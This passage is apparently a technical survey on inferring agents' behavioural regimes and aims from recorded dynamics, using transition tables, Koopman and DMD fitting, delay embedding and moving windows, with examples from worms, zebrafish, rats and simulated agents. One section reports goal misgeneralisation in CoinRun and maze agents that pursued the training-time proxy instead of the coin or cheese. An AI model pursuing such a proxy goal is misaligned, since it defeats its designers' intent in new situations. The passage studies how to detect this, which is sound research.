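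| Pirouette | turns towards the back; deep turns towards the belly; reversals followed by shallower turns |

The average stay in these states was only 1.65 seconds, about twice the lag, so "regime" is a loose term for them. Costa and colleagues stopped at seven states because further ones were even shorter and harder to interpret. That choice is reasonable, but it is based on interpretability rather than a gap in the spectrum.

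### What connects a regime to a purpose?

The eigenvalues and the transition table don't show what a pirouette is for, so Costa and colleagues simulated worms that stayed in one of the seven states. They converted the simulated postures into paths using a model of the drag on the worm's body, then measured how much of a disc around the starting point the body swept over in 100 seconds. They used this area as a measure of the chance of finding food scattered evenly across the disc.

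Pirouettes and slow runs did best in small discs, because they kept the worm searching nearby, while fast runs did best in large discs. The time that real worms spent in each state closely matched the state's relative success in a large disc, several body lengths across. Costa and colleagues compare this to *probability matching*, in which an animal chooses each option in proportion to how often it is rewarded, instead of always choosing the best one.

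Costa and colleagues brought the criterion of food-finding to the analysis from outside. The plates contained no food, and a worm looking for anything else scattered evenly over the plate would have received the same scores. They chose food because biologists already knew that worms make shorter paths with more sharp turns when they encounter food, and turn less and travel further when removed from it. These changes are better evidence than the simulation that the behaviour serves to find food, because they show the behaviour responding to food.

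The matching result is weaker because it concerns seven states and one range of patch sizes, and a worm trying to find as much food as possible in such a patch would use only the fast runs with long body waves. Costa and colleagues suggest that matching may be sensible when the environment keeps changing. This is plausible, but it changes the assumed problem after the simpler objective failed to explain the behaviour. They propose testing the idea directly by changing how often each strategy succeeds and seeing whether the worms adjust.

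*Unraveling phenotypic variation in multiscale behavioral dynamics* (Sridhar, Wyart and Costa, 2026) reports more direct evidence of purpose in larval zebrafish, which turn their eyes inwards when they try to catch prey. The researchers identified regimes from sequences of swimming movements, without using eye position. They compared 83 fish raised with tiny prey called paramecia with 65 that had never met prey. While hunting paramecia, the experienced fish more often entered a regime of approach swims and sharp turns typical of hunting. They also stayed in it slightly longer (1.64 movements on average, compared with 1.50) and spent more time with their eyes turned inwards.

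With rotifers, another type of prey, experienced fish instead spent less time in the hunting regime and less time with their eyes turned inwards. Earlier research had found that fish raised with rotifers hunt less but more efficiently, and Sridhar and colleagues suggest that they may catch this prey faster. The eye movements help to identify the regime as hunting, but the time an animal spends in a regime is a poor measure of how much it values the result, because a fish that catches prey quickly can spend less time hunting without wanting prey any less.

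### Fitting an operator to each stretch of data

Another approach is to detect changes in the dynamics instead of groups of states that the agent rarely leaves. In *Dynamical System Segmentation for Information Measures in Motion*, Berrueta, Pervan and colleagues (2019) cut a recording into overlapping windows and fit a separate Koopman matrix to each. They then cluster the matrices by their entries and treat each cluster as a type of behaviour. Finally, they train a classifier to predict the cluster from the state, which divides the state space into regions and lets them label new recordings.

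They tested the method on 53 people who used a robotic handle to control a virtual cart with a pendulum attached. The task was to swing the pendulum upright and keep it there for as much of each 30-second trial as possible. Everyone completed 30 trials in each of two sessions. Forty people received assistance in one session, with the order balanced across the group, and the other 13 never received it. The assistance filtered each person's movements so that they always pushed in the direction an optimal controller would choose.

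To identify the behaviours needed for the task, Berrueta and colleagues first applied the method to 30 simulated trials by an optimal controller. It found three:

| Behaviour | Controller's share of time |
|---|---|
| adding energy to swing the pendulum up | 24% |
| removing energy to slow it down | 13% |
| stabilising it | 63% |

They then labelled the human recordings and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the controller's shares and each person's. The average was 0.076 with assistance and 0.208 without it, and all 40 people were closer to the controller with assistance. The control group's averages for its two sessions, 0.204 and 0.194, did not differ significantly. For comparison, someone who spent a third of the time on each behaviour would score about 0.20.

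The divergence distinguished assisted from unassisted sessions with a standardised effect size of 2.1, compared with 1.0 for the usual measure, the squared distance from the upright position. However, the assistance pushed people towards the choices of an optimal controller, and the divergence measured their resemblance to one. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect a controller's influence, which is easier than detecting what an unaided person is trying to do. The divergence also ignores the order of the behaviours, so someone could match the controller's share of each behaviour while doing them at the wrong times.

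As in the worm study, the purpose came from outside the segmentation. Berrueta and colleagues set the upright position as the controller's target and chose how heavily to penalise deviations from it. They could also segment a person's recordings without the controller, but they would then have no standard for judging success.

### How false regimes arise

The segmentation results depended heavily on the dictionary. The main analysis used ten observables, some of them nonlinear. When Berrueta and colleagues used only linear observables with the same settings, 5% of people appeared closer to the controller when assisted. After they adjusted the settings to obtain three behaviours again, the figure was still only 30%, so the same movement data led to the opposite conclusion for most people.

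The two-target agent illustrates one reason for this sensitivity. If we fit a straight line to each short stretch of its path, the slope is about 2 near 0, where the agent moves away from the boundary, and about 0.25 near either target. A clustering algorithm could report two types of dynamics, although the agent follows one rule throughout. With the observables 1 and $1/x^2$, every stretch that determines a matrix gives the same one, so the apparent change disappears. A window that contains a real switch can cause a different error, because its matrix mixes the regimes and may belong to neither. If the agent barely moves during a window, the data may not determine a matrix.

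Counting transitions avoids the choice of nonlinear observables but requires other choices:

| | Counting transitions | Clustering operators |
|---|---|---|
| A regime is | a group of states that the agent rarely leaves | a group of windows with similar fitted dynamics |
| The analyst chooses | measurements, stack length, cells, lag | measurements, dictionary, window length and overlap, minimum cluster size |
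| The number of regimes comes from | the spectral gap, or a decision to stop dividing | the clustering algorithm and its settings |
| False regimes can come from | a lag that is too short, or rarely visited cells | a poor dictionary, mixed windows, or too little motion |

Counting has an advantage for finding lasting activities because it tests directly whether the agent stays in a group of states, whereas the groups found by clustering operators need not last. But if the measurements leave out something important, a robot may carry out two activities in the same measured states. Clustering operators can then separate the two activities by how the robot moves, while counting visits to those states may merge them.

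Neither approach guarantees that the regimes are the most useful ones. *An early warning indicator for atmospheric blocking events using transfer operators* (2015) looks for two weather regimes because a histogram of the data has two peaks. Its algorithm assigns every cell to one of them, including cells that the atmosphere only passes through. The paper also acknowledges that more persistent regimes may exist that the chosen measurements cannot detect. Similarly, a robot's position might reveal which aisle it is in but not whether it is carrying anything.

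Sridhar and colleagues check how many regimes a recording can support. They divide the states into an increasing number of regimes and, at each stage, compare the transition tables of two individuals. They then simulate pairs of individuals that share the same table to see how different two tables would look by chance. For both zebrafish and swimming bacteria, the real differences exceeded the simulated ones up to about 20 regimes. An earlier analysis of the same fish used seven regimes and so missed real differences between individuals, though this does not mean that fish have 20 natural activities. The check assumes that each individual's transition probabilities stay roughly constant during the recording, which they say is often untrue.

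A model can also contain a transition table that contributes little to the states it infers. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, a 2026 study of animal movement, acknowledges that its model of switching between states is a simplification, because animals have memory. Replacing the learned transition table with random ones only slightly changed the states inferred from neural activity. The inferred states may still be accurate, but their accuracy is not evidence that the model has learned when the animal will switch.

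### A change of regime in the brain

Some changes of regime may be hard to see from behaviour alone. In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied rats that heard clicks from the left and right and had to turn towards the side with more clicks. They recorded hundreds of neurons at a time in the frontal cortex and striatum. At first, the sounds largely drove the neural activity. Later, the activity depended mostly on its own internal dynamics and moved in a different direction. Luo and colleagues proposed that the rat commits to a choice at the transition between these phases.

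They estimated this moment separately for each trial. It varied widely and did not occur at a fixed time after the sounds began or before the rat responded. If the rat has committed to a choice by then, later clicks should not affect it. The behavioural data confirmed this prediction. This is strong evidence for the interpretation, because the clicks could easily have continued to matter.

Huang and colleagues applied InputDSA, which they also used on the odour-tracking agents, to neural activity from four of the rats. They compressed the activity to three dimensions, used the numbers of left and right clicks as inputs, and fitted separate matrices before and after the estimated time of commitment. After commitment, the matrix $A$ for the internal dynamics had a stronger effect and slower-decaying modes, while the matrix $B$ for the clicks had a weaker effect. These results agree with those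 of Luo and colleagues.

However, Huang and colleagues took the time of the switch from the earlier study instead of detecting it, so their analysis describes how the dynamics differ before and after a given time. Because the earlier study had estimated that time from the same neural recordings, the agreement is not independent confirmation.

The change in the matrices also has more than one possible explanation. Huang and colleagues show that errors in the recorded input make estimates of $B$ too small and can make estimates of $A$ too large. The same pattern could therefore appear if the clicks stopped reaching these brain regions after commitment, even if the regions would still have responded to them. Both explanations are consistent with the rat having decided, but they involve changes in different parts of the brain.

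## When part of the state is hidden

A rat that has decided to turn left may not have moved yet, so a camera does not record the decision. The decision is still part of the rat's state because it affects what the rat does next. An agent's memory, current intention and battery charge can be hidden in the same way. Under such *partial observability*, an agent that follows a fixed rule can look random, and the fitted spectrum can be badly wrong.

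### An agent that seems to flip a coin

Suppose an agent shuttles between three positions: 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1 and so on. From 0 or 2 it always goes to 1. From 1 it goes to 0 half the time and to 2 half the time, so the transition table is

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\0.5&0&0.5\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1, 0 and −1. The −1 comes from the alternation between the middle and an end. The eigenfunction for 0 is $x-1$, whose average next value is zero from every position. According to this table, knowing which end the agent is at tells us nothing about where it will be two steps later. In fact it will always be at the other end.

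The hidden variable is the direction of travel at 1, and the previous position reveals it. If we record pairs of previous and present positions, the agent repeats (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1) in that order. Each pair has exactly one successor and the four form a single cycle, so the eigenvalues are 1, $i$, −1 and $-i$. The eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$ represent this four-step cycle and replace the eigenvalue 0 from the first table, which averaged over the two directions.

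*Koopman operator-based discussion on partial observation in stochastic systems* (Ohkubo, 2025) describes how leaving out variables makes a deterministic system look stochastic. The residual check does not reveal whether apparent randomness comes from a hidden variable or from real chance. On the shuttle, the eigenvalue 0 and the function $x-1$ have a residual of 1, and an agent that really flipped a coin at position 1 would have the same table and the same residual. Adding the previous position to the state distinguishes the two. For the coin-flipping agent, the pairs of previous and current positions have eigenvalues 1, −1, 0 and 0, so no four-step cycle appears.

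### Takens' theorem

Stacking successive measurements to stand in for unmeasured state is *delay embedding*. Floris Takens proved in 1981 that it can work with a single sensor. Botvinick-Greenhouse, Oprea and colleagues (2024), in *Measure-Theoretic Time-Delay Embedding*, give a version for continuous time. The state moves smoothly on a smooth, bounded surface of dimension $d$ without edges, and a sensor $h$ takes $m$ readings at intervals of $\tau$:

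$$\big(h(x(t)),\,h(x(t+\tau)),\,\dots,\,h(x(t+(m-1)\tau))\big).$$

The theorem assumes that

- $m$ is at least $2d+1$;
- at every resting point, the eigenvalues of the linearised motion over time $\tau$ are all different and none equals 1;
- no cycle has a period of exactly $\tau, 2\tau, \dots$ or $m\tau$.

For a *generic* smooth sensor, different states then give different stacks, and the correspondence is smooth in both directions. "Generic" means that sensors that work still work after any small enough change, and that any other sensor can be made to work by an arbitrarily small change. Because the stacks relabel the states, the dynamics have the same eigenvalues in both.

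The condition on periods excludes cases such as a robot that circles a room once a minute while the observer takes one reading a minute. All the readings in a stack are then the same, however long the stack is. The first condition exists because a $d$-dimensional surface can cross itself when we squeeze it into too few dimensions. A loop drawn on paper may have a crossing that no small nudge removes, but in three dimensions a small nudge lifts one strand over the other.

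The number of readings needed can depend on the dimension of the attractor instead of that of the whole state space. Barański, Gutman and Śpiewak (2022), in *Prediction of dynamical systems from time-delayed measurements with self-intersections*, quote a theorem by Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli that covers bounded sets of fractional dimension, which include many chaotic attractors. For example, a robot with dozens of joint angles may settle into a gait that traces a single loop. Three readings of a generic sensor would then identify its place in the gait, but would not show how the robot behaves before it settles.

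Barański and colleagues prove that prediction needs about half as many readings as reconstruction. For a typical sensor, any number of readings greater than the dimension is enough to predict the next reading from almost every state. On a loop with one crossing, for instance, two readings are ambiguous only at the crossing, which the agent almost never occupies exactly. Their result also covers systems in which different states lead to the same next state, whereas reconstruction generally requires that the motion can be run backwards. This matters for goal-seeking agents because many paths in a grid may merge on the way to the goal.

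The Sauer–Yorke–Casdagli theorem covers generic, or typical, sensors, and an observer cannot assume that a convenient sensor is one of them. The shuttle's four states are separate points, so their dimension is 0, and by the theorem a single reading from a typical sensor is enough. Such a sensor would read slightly differently at 1 depending on the direction of travel. A position sensor reads the same in both directions, so it is an exception and needs two readings.

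### Fitting an operator to stacked readings

*Hankel-DMD* is extended DMD with delayed measurements as the dictionary. It takes its name from the Hankel matrix, in which each row is the record shifted by one step. On the shuttle, let $d(t)=x(t)-1$ be the displacement from the middle. It runs −1, 0, 1, 0, and the best prediction from the last two values is exact:

$$d(t+1)=-d(t-1).$$

The eigenvalues satisfy $\lambda^2=-1$, so they are $i$ and $-i$. Adding a constant observable contributes 1. The eigenvalue −1 is missing because the position contains only a four-step oscillation, and linear combinations of positions cannot create a two-step one. Adding $d^2$ to the dictionary recovers the eigenvalue −1.

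Delays can help even when nothing is hidden, because without them DMD returns at most as many eigenvalues as there are measured variables (*Time-Delay Observables for Koopman*, 2018). *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023) applies Hankel-DMD to flow past a cylinder, using only the horizontal velocity at one point downstream. The estimates of the first 11 eigenvalues converged as the record grew. This is strong evidence that one sensor can be enough, although the flow is an easy case because it repeats regularly. Arbabi and Mezić, who introduced the method, prove in *Ergodic theory, Dynamic Mode Decomposition and Computation of Spectral Properties* (2016) that it converges under suitable conditions, but there is no general rate of convergence, as with other averages over data.

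An analyst rarely knows $d$, so has to choose the number of delays from the data. A common method is to look for *false nearest neighbours*. For example, two visits to position 1 look identical until the analyst adds the previous positions, 0 and 2, which are far apart. The analyst keeps adding earlier readings until few neighbours separate in this way. Botvinick-Greenhouse and colleagues also list Cao's method and mutual information, which measures how much we can learn about one reading from another and helps the analyst choose the interval between them.

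Another approach is to stop lengthening the stack when predictions no longer improve, as the worm study did. Huang and colleagues recommend testing predictions on data not used in the fit, and penalising models with more dimensions. The test data are essential because without them a random agent can appear to follow a deterministic rule. Suppose we record the coin-flipping agent for 100 steps and stack 20 readings at a time. There are more than a thousand possible stacks, so most of those in the record occur only once and have a single recorded successor.

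### Hidden variables as memory and noise

The *Mori–Zwanzig formalism*, which comes from statistical physics, shows what the hidden variables do to the equation for the visible ones. Suppose an agent has a visible position $x$ and a hidden variable $h$, which follow

$$x(t+1)=a\,x(t)+h(t),\qquad h(t+1)=c\,h(t)+b\,x(t).$$

Substituting the second equation into the first again and again removes $h$ at every time except the start:

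$$x(t+1)=a\,x(t)+b\sum_{s=1}^{t}c^{\,s-1}x(t-s)+c^{\,t}h(0).$$

The first term depends only on the present. The sum is the memory term. It appears because past positions influenced the hidden variable, which now influences the position. The last term is what remains of the hidden variable's starting value. Physicists call it noise because an observer cannot predict it from the visible data, even though the system is deterministic.

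*Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics and Optimal Prediction of Partially-Observed Complex Systems* (2022) obtains the general discrete-time equation by projecting the Koopman operator onto the observed variables. For linear systems in continuous time, Wang, Benner and Heiland (2026), in *Partial Observation of Linear Systems with the Mori-Zwanzig Formalism*, derive all three terms exactly. One of their examples is a frictionless oscillator whose velocity $v$ is hidden:

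$$\dot x(t)=v(0)-\omega^2\int_0^t x(t-s)\,ds.$$

The velocity at any moment is the starting velocity plus the accumulated pull of all past positions. In this memory term, old positions have the same weight as recent ones, yet two position readings are enough to predict the next. If the oscillator turns through an angle $\theta$ between readings, then $x(t+1)=2\cos\theta\,x(t)-x(t-1)$. With a quarter-turn between readings, this becomes $x(t+1)=-x(t-1)$, the rule for the shuttle. The length of the memory term is therefore a poor guide to the number of delays needed.

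Wang and colleagues also simulated a chain of five oscillators, two of them hidden, and a wave with a quarter of its area hidden. In both cases, the reduced equations closely reproduced the visible motion. This confirms the algebra, but the equations contain the hidden part's dynamics and starting values, which an observer would not have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a practical model would have to infer or approximate these.

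*Koopman Operator, Geometry, and Learning* (2020) warns against replacing the unknown terms with random noise. It traces the memory and noise terms to observables that do not capture the whole state and to the continuous part of the spectrum. For the shuttle, replacing the hidden direction with a coin flip gives the right share of visits to each end, but it also produces runs such as 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which the agent never makes. An analyst might wrongly conclude from these runs that the agent sometimes prefers one end.

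If the system is itself random, the memory equation describes expected readings, not actual ones. Ohkubo points out that the usual argument for delays then no longer applies directly. In simulations of two noisy systems, adding delays still improved accuracy more than adding higher powers of the measured variables.

### Where delays fail

Takens' theorem assumes perfect readings. Suppose a sensor on the shuttle reads 0.99 at the middle when the agent is heading left and 1.01 when it is heading right. In theory, one reading identifies the state, but measurement errors of 0.1 make the two directions indistinguishable. *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016) explains that a delay map can preserve the topology of an attractor and still place distant states close together. *A First Analysis of the Stability of Takens' Embedding* (2014) notes that analysts therefore usually take more readings than the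 theorem requires. On the shuttle, a second reading easily separates the directions, because the previous positions differ by 2.

Randomness in the motion is harder to handle than sensor errors. Botvinick-Greenhouse and colleagues describe extensions of the theorem to systems with finitely many kinds of random disturbance, where the number of readings grows with the number of kinds. These extensions fail for general random forcing. Their own method matches whole distributions of stacks and states instead of individual pairs, and it works better on sparse, noisy data. However, it learns from a record of the full state, so someone must have measured the hidden variables at least once.

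External inputs cause a similar problem. *Distance preservation in state-space methods for detecting causal interactions in dynamical systems* (2023) describes a *forced* version of Takens' theorem, in which readings from a driven system can also reveal the state of whatever drives it. If a lamp moves in a regular circle, an observer can work out where it is from the path of an agent that follows it. This works because the lamp follows its own fixed rule. If a person moves the lamp at will, past readings do not determine its next position, and the observer has to record the lamp's position separately.

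Some kinds of memory need very long stacks. Suppose an agent visits one end 50 times before it switches to the other, so its positions are 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, then 2, 1, 2, 1. To tell whether it is about to switch, the stack has to contain 100 readings. The record also has to contain several switches, or the fit cannot capture when they happen. Long stacks are a problem for methods that count transitions, because stacking six readings of one variable can produce as many cells as measuring six variables.

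### When inputs reach the hidden part

If hidden variables also respond to inputs, delays can create a new error. For example, if a command drives a hidden motor that keeps 90% of its speed from one step to the next, the command affects the robot's position with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on over successive steps. A DMDc fit with delayed commands may put these weights into the input matrix $B$, although the 0.9 comes from the motor's own dynamics and belongs in the state matrix $A$. Two robots that receive commands in the same way but have different friction would then seem to respond differently to commands. Huang and colleagues derive this bias for general linear systems.

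Their remedy is *subspace identification*, a method from control engineering that estimates the hidden state before fitting the two matrices:

1. Stack the readings and inputs into a "past" and a "future" around each moment.
2. Remove the part of the future readings that the future inputs explain.
3. Keep only what past readings and inputs can predict, which removes noise unrelated to the past.
4. Find the strongest patterns in what remains. Their number estimates how many state variables there are, and their strengths at each moment estimate the state.
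5. Fit the next state to the present state and input.

The method works because it defines the state as the information in the past that helps predict the future once the coming inputs are known. When the estimated state includes the motor's speed, $B$ only has to describe a command's immediate effect. The state's coordinates are arbitrary, so the method can indicate that two hidden variables exist but can't identify either as motor speed or an intention.

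Huang and colleagues tested this on simulated, mildly nonlinear systems with 20 dimensions, of which they observed two. They paired each of two state matrices with each of two input matrices to make four systems. They ran each system four times for 5,000 steps, with different random inputs each time, and checked whether the fitted matrices grouped the 16 runs correctly. The *silhouette score* measures this by comparing distances within a group with distances to the nearest other group. It is 1 for tight, well-separated groups and about 0 when the groups overlap.

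| Fitting method | Score for state dynamics | Score for input effects |
|---|---|---|
| DMD with delays | 0.60 | not estimated |
| DMDc with delays | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| subspace identification | 0.94 | 0.83 |

These scores come from one set of random matrices, but subspace identification also did best across 100 sets. The difference in scores for state dynamics is less important than it looks, because a score of about 0.7 can still correspond to perfect classification. For input effects, however, DMDc's score of 0.19 means that it largely failed to separate the groups. When Huang and colleagues increased the number of dimensions to 1,000 but still observed only two, subspace identification continued to separate the input effects, and DMDc remained unreliable.

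The simulations used random inputs that did not depend on the state, which made the problem easier. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) tested simpler systems with both independent and state-dependent inputs. With independent inputs and a true eigenvalue of 0.60, subspace identification gave 0.60 at every input strength, while the DMD estimate rose from 0.60 to 0.67 as the inputs grew stronger. When the inputs depended strongly on the state, the eigenvalue from subspace identification became unreliable and could exceed 1. An observer who treats an agent's sensations as inputs may face this harder case, as with the odour-tracking flies.

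### Agents that act alike in every recorded situation

Delays can reveal a hidden variable only if it has affected the readings. Suppose there are two versions of the shuttle agent. The first turns round when it reaches an end, while the second takes two steps right and then two steps left, wherever it is. Both produce 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 and have eigenvalues 1, $i$, −1 and $-i$. To tell them apart, we can wait until the agent has stepped from 0 to 1 and then put it back at 0. The first agent goes to 1 and on to 2. The second has already taken one of its two steps to the right, so it goes to 1 and turns back.

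More generally, if two agents in the same environment choose the same action in every recorded situation, including every state of memory, they produce the same data and therefore the same fits. This was also true of the two agents that differed only in a region no trajectory had entered. Longer stacks cannot distinguish such agents, because their whole recorded histories agree. Objectives can be ambiguous even when the whole policy is known, but here the policies themselves differ in situations the record does not cover.

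Published cases of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a trained agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, show that this happens in practice. In a 2022 paper, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents in CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. They also trained agents in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, and those agents still went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.

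In the CoinRun training data, the distance to the coin and the distance to the end of the level are practically the same observable, so no fit can tell which one matters, as with the lamp that stayed at 3. The solution is to create situations in which the candidate aims lead to different actions:

| Possible explanations | Intervention | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| wants the coin, or the end of the level | put the coin behind the agent | whether it turns back |
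| wants the cheese, or the corner | move the cheese to another corner | which corner it goes to |
| follows a visible target, or remembers a place | move the target while the agent watches | whether it changes course |
| prefers the charger, or goes there only to recharge | start it at the same place with a full battery | whether it still goes to the charger |

Whether moving the coin distinguishes a coin-seeker from an end-seeker depends on where the agent starts and when the trial ends. Suppose a corridor has cells 0 to 10, the agent starts at 0, and we move the coin from 10 to 4. If the trial ends when the agent touches the coin, both kinds of agent run right and touch it, so we can't tell them apart. If the agent starts at 7 instead, a coin-seeker should go left and an end-seeker right, so one step can distinguish them.

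An agent that doesn't turn back may still have the coin as its goal. If it was trained only on levels that run from left to right, it may never have learned to approach the coin from the right. We can check this by giving it another reason to move left. The agent may also change its behaviour only after a cue that appeared in neither the record nor our tests.

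## When the dynamics change over time

Even without a hidden cue, an agent's behaviour may change over time because its rule of motion changes. Agents learn, their motors wear out, their targets move and people rearrange their surroundings. Under such *nonstationarity*, each time step has its own map $F$ and its own Koopman operator, and a single operator fitted to the whole record mixes them.

Suppose we record single steps of the agent on the line, starting from the same set of positions on each of two days. On the first day its target is at 3, so it moves from $x$ to $(x+3)/2$. On the second day its target is at 8, so it moves from $x$ to $(x+8)/2$. A fit to both days gives the average, $(x+5.5)/2$, which has an attracting resting point at 5.5. The agent never had a target there, and more data from the same two days would not correct the mistake.

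### A target that keeps moving

Now let the target move at a constant speed $v$ while the agent halves its distance to the target's current position $g$:

$$x(t+1)=\frac{x(t)+g(t)}{2},\qquad g(t+1)=g(t)+v.$$

The gap $d=g-x$ then follows $d(t+1)=d(t)/2+v$. At a gap of $2v$, the agent's move closes as much distance as the target adds, so the gap stays constant. Any difference from $2v$ halves at each step, which gives an eigenvalue of 0.5, and the agent ends up following the target at a distance of $2v$.

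Fitting position alone gives a very different result. Once the lag is steady, each position is $v$ more than the last. A fit with the observables 1 and $x$ then gives $y=x+v$, which has the eigenvalue 1 (twice) and no resting point. The residual is zero, so the usual check does not detect the problem.

Using only recent data doesn't help. If $v=1$, the target starts at 3 and the agent at 11, the agent visits 7, 5.5, 5.25, 5.63 and 6.31. Three successive positions are just enough to fit a line:

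| Positions | Fitted eigenvalue | Fitted resting point |
|---|---|---|
| 11, 7, 5.5 | 0.38 | 4.6, attracting |
| 7, 5.5, 5.25 | 0.17 | 5.2, attracting |
| 5.5, 5.25, 5.63 | −1.5 | 5.4, repelling |
| 5.25, 5.63, 6.31 | 1.83 | 4.8, repelling |

The agent followed the same policy throughout, and the eigenvalue for the gap was always 0.5.

We can't fully identify the aim even from the gap. An escort that anticipates the target's movement and deliberately stays 2 units behind it would produce the same record as this pursuer at $v=1$. We could tell them apart by speeding up the target to $v=2$, because the pursuer would fall back to 4 units behind while the escort would stay at 2.

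### Moving windows and forgetting

If the rule changes slowly, an analyst can keep refitting the operator to recent data. *Online dynamic mode decomposition for time-varying systems* (Zhang, Rowley and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to do this. *Windowed DMD* uses the last $w$ snapshot pairs and drops the oldest when a new one arrives. *Online DMD* keeps all pairs but can multiply the weight of old ones by a forgetting factor $\rho$ at each step. With $\rho=2^{-1/m}$, a pair loses half its weight every $m$ steps.

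Neither method has to start again when a new pair $(x,y)$ arrives. Online DMD corrects the old matrix in proportion to its prediction error:

$$A_{\text{new}}=A+\gamma\,(y-Ax)\,x^TP.$$

Here $P$ summarises how much the past data varied in each direction, and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. With $n$ observables, each update takes about $4n^2$ multiplications for online DMD (40,000 for 100 observables) and $8n^2$ for windowed DMD, which also has to store the last $w$ snapshots.

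Limited data is a more serious problem. A window must contain at least as many pairs as observables, and more if the data are noisy, but it must also be short enough that the agent barely changes within it. Forgetting also limits the data available to the fit. Khamesi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CHASM* that the weights sum to at most $1/(1-\rho)$. With $\rho=0.95$, the fit uses the equivalent of at most 20 samples, however long the record is.

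Zhang and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated oscillator whose frequency doubled over 100 samples. A fit to all the data lagged behind the change, while a fit to a window of 10 pairs followed it. Online DMD adapted faster with $\rho=0.8$ than with 0.95. They also used pressure readings from 13 microphones on a plate in a wind tunnel. The fitted frequencies stayed almost constant when the fit used the whole record but varied when it used a half-second window. Nobody knows the true frequencies in the tunnel, so some of that variation may be noise. *An Incremental Approach to Online Dynamic Mode Decomposition for Time-Varying Systems* (Alfatlawi and Srivastava, 2019) extends the approach to recordings with many channels but only a few underlying patterns, such as electrical recordings of the brain.

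### When a moving window gives the wrong answer

Maćešić, Črnjarić-Žic and Mezić (2017), in *Koopman Operator Family Spectrum for Nonautonomous Systems*, prove that moving windows can be wrong even with perfect data. They consider a point that circles a centre at a changing speed $\omega(t)$ while its distance from the centre grows at a rate $\sigma(t)$. For a window of three samples, the fitted growth rate is approximately

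$$\sigma+\frac{\dot\omega}{2\omega},$$

where $\dot\omega$ is the rate at which the turning speed changes. The second term is an error, and finer sampling does not remove it.

In one of their examples, the turning speed varies between 1.5 and 2.5 radians per second while the distance from the centre stays constant. The formula gives a false growth rate of up to about 0.4 per second, enough to enlarge the circle by half in a second if it lasted. When the turning slows down, the rate becomes negative, because each step is shorter than the last and a fixed linear rule can only reproduce that by shrinking the circle. An agent that circles a building and gradually slows down could therefore seem to be spiralling in towards the centre, and an analyst might report an attractor there.

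The oscillator test by Zhang and colleagues would not have revealed this error, because it compared frequencies. The theorem implies that these are correct in the three-sample case if the growth rate is constant.

Maćešić and colleagues conclude that moving windows give wrong results for systems that change over time, but this seems too general. If the turning speed changes by 1% per second, the false growth rate is only 0.5% per second, which matters only when we are looking for a very slow decay. The error also comes from using successive samples of a single run. If we start several copies of an agent in different states at the same moment, all the resulting pairs follow the same map, and even a one-step window can identify it. This usually requires a simulator.

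### A family of operators

We can define a separate operator for every pair of times, which avoids assuming that the rule is constant within each window. Maćešić and colleagues write $K^{(t,s)}$ for the operator that sends an observable at time $s$ to its value at a later time $t$. Operators for successive intervals combine into one for the whole interval, and the eigenvalues depend on both the start and end times.

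In one dimension, the eigenvalues of separate steps can simply be multiplied. If the agent on the line closes half its distance in the first step and a tenth of what remains in the second, the eigenvalue for both steps together is $0.5\times0.9=0.45$. In more dimensions, the eigenvalues of the separate steps may be a poor guide to the combined motion. Maćešić and colleagues describe an oscillator whose frequency alternates between 2 and 1 radians per second, switching every second. At either frequency alone, it would oscillate forever without growing. With the switching, multiplying the two one-second matrices shows that part of the motion grows by a factor of about 1.8 every two seconds. A robot that alternates between two controllers on a timer could become unstable in the same way, and the eigenvalues for each controller would not show it.

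To estimate the family for systems with sudden changes, they fit short windows and look for spikes in the fitting error, which occur when a window spans a switch. They discard those fits and keep the previous matrix until the error falls. On noiseless simulated data, this recovered the switching oscillator's eigenvalues almost exactly. For gradual changes, they track the distance from the centre and the direction separately, which removes the false growth, but the analyst must know the centre, and hence suitable observables, in advance.

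An operator family describes the dynamics only for the times it covers. To forecast where an agent will settle, we also need to know how its rule will change after those times.

### Making the slow variable part of the state

We can handle the moving target by recording its position as well. The combined state $(x,g)$ then follows a fixed rule, and $x-g+2v$ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue 0.5.

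Sometimes earlier positions can replace the missing variable. For the agent that pursues a target at constant speed,

$$x(t+1)=2.5\,x(t)-2\,x(t-1)+0.5\,x(t-2),$$

and the eigenvalues are 0.5, 1 and 1. This works only while the target keeps its speed, and the record has to include data from before the lag becomes steady.

Delays are much less useful for variables such as hunger or skill, which may change only once during a recording. *Fluctuating landscapes and heavy tails in animal behavior* explains that such a recording contains too few independent samples of the slow variable to infer it from delayed measurements. Adding clock time to the state would make the rule fixed by definition, but no state would ever recur, so we could not learn from repeated visits.

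### Foraging worms and long dwell times

The same study uses the recordings in which Costa and colleagues had found runs and pirouettes to show what a fixed model misses in real behaviour. The researchers tracked the worms' values on the slow eigenfunction that separates runs from pirouettes, and fitted a random process whose average movement and noise depended only on the current value.

This model reproduced most dwell times (the lengths of individual runs and pirouettes) but produced too few very long ones. It also missed correlations that lasted more than about ten seconds. The full transition table between microstates had the same problem, so simplifying the data to one variable did not cause it.

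The researchers then refitted the process in five-minute windows, moving the window forward 30 seconds at a time. The new model reproduced both the long dwell times and the long correlations. Some improvement was likely because the new model was far more flexible. But the fitted dynamics also changed in a biologically plausible way, with runs becoming more stable over time, as we would expect of worms removed from food.

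A fixed switching rate $\omega$ gives exponential dwell times, with density $\omega e^{-\omega t}$. When the rate changes slowly, the record mixes dwell times from many rates:

$$f(t)\propto\int p(\omega)\,\omega\cdot\omega e^{-\omega t}\,d\omega.$$

Here $p(\omega)$ describes how much time the animal spends at each rate. The extra $\omega$ is there because periods of frequent switching contribute more dwell times. In the study's model, the animal has to cross a barrier to leave a regime, and the rate falls exponentially with the barrier's height. If the heights vary evenly over a wide range, $p(\omega)$ is proportional to $1/\omega$ and the integral gives

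$$f(t)\sim t^{-2}.$$

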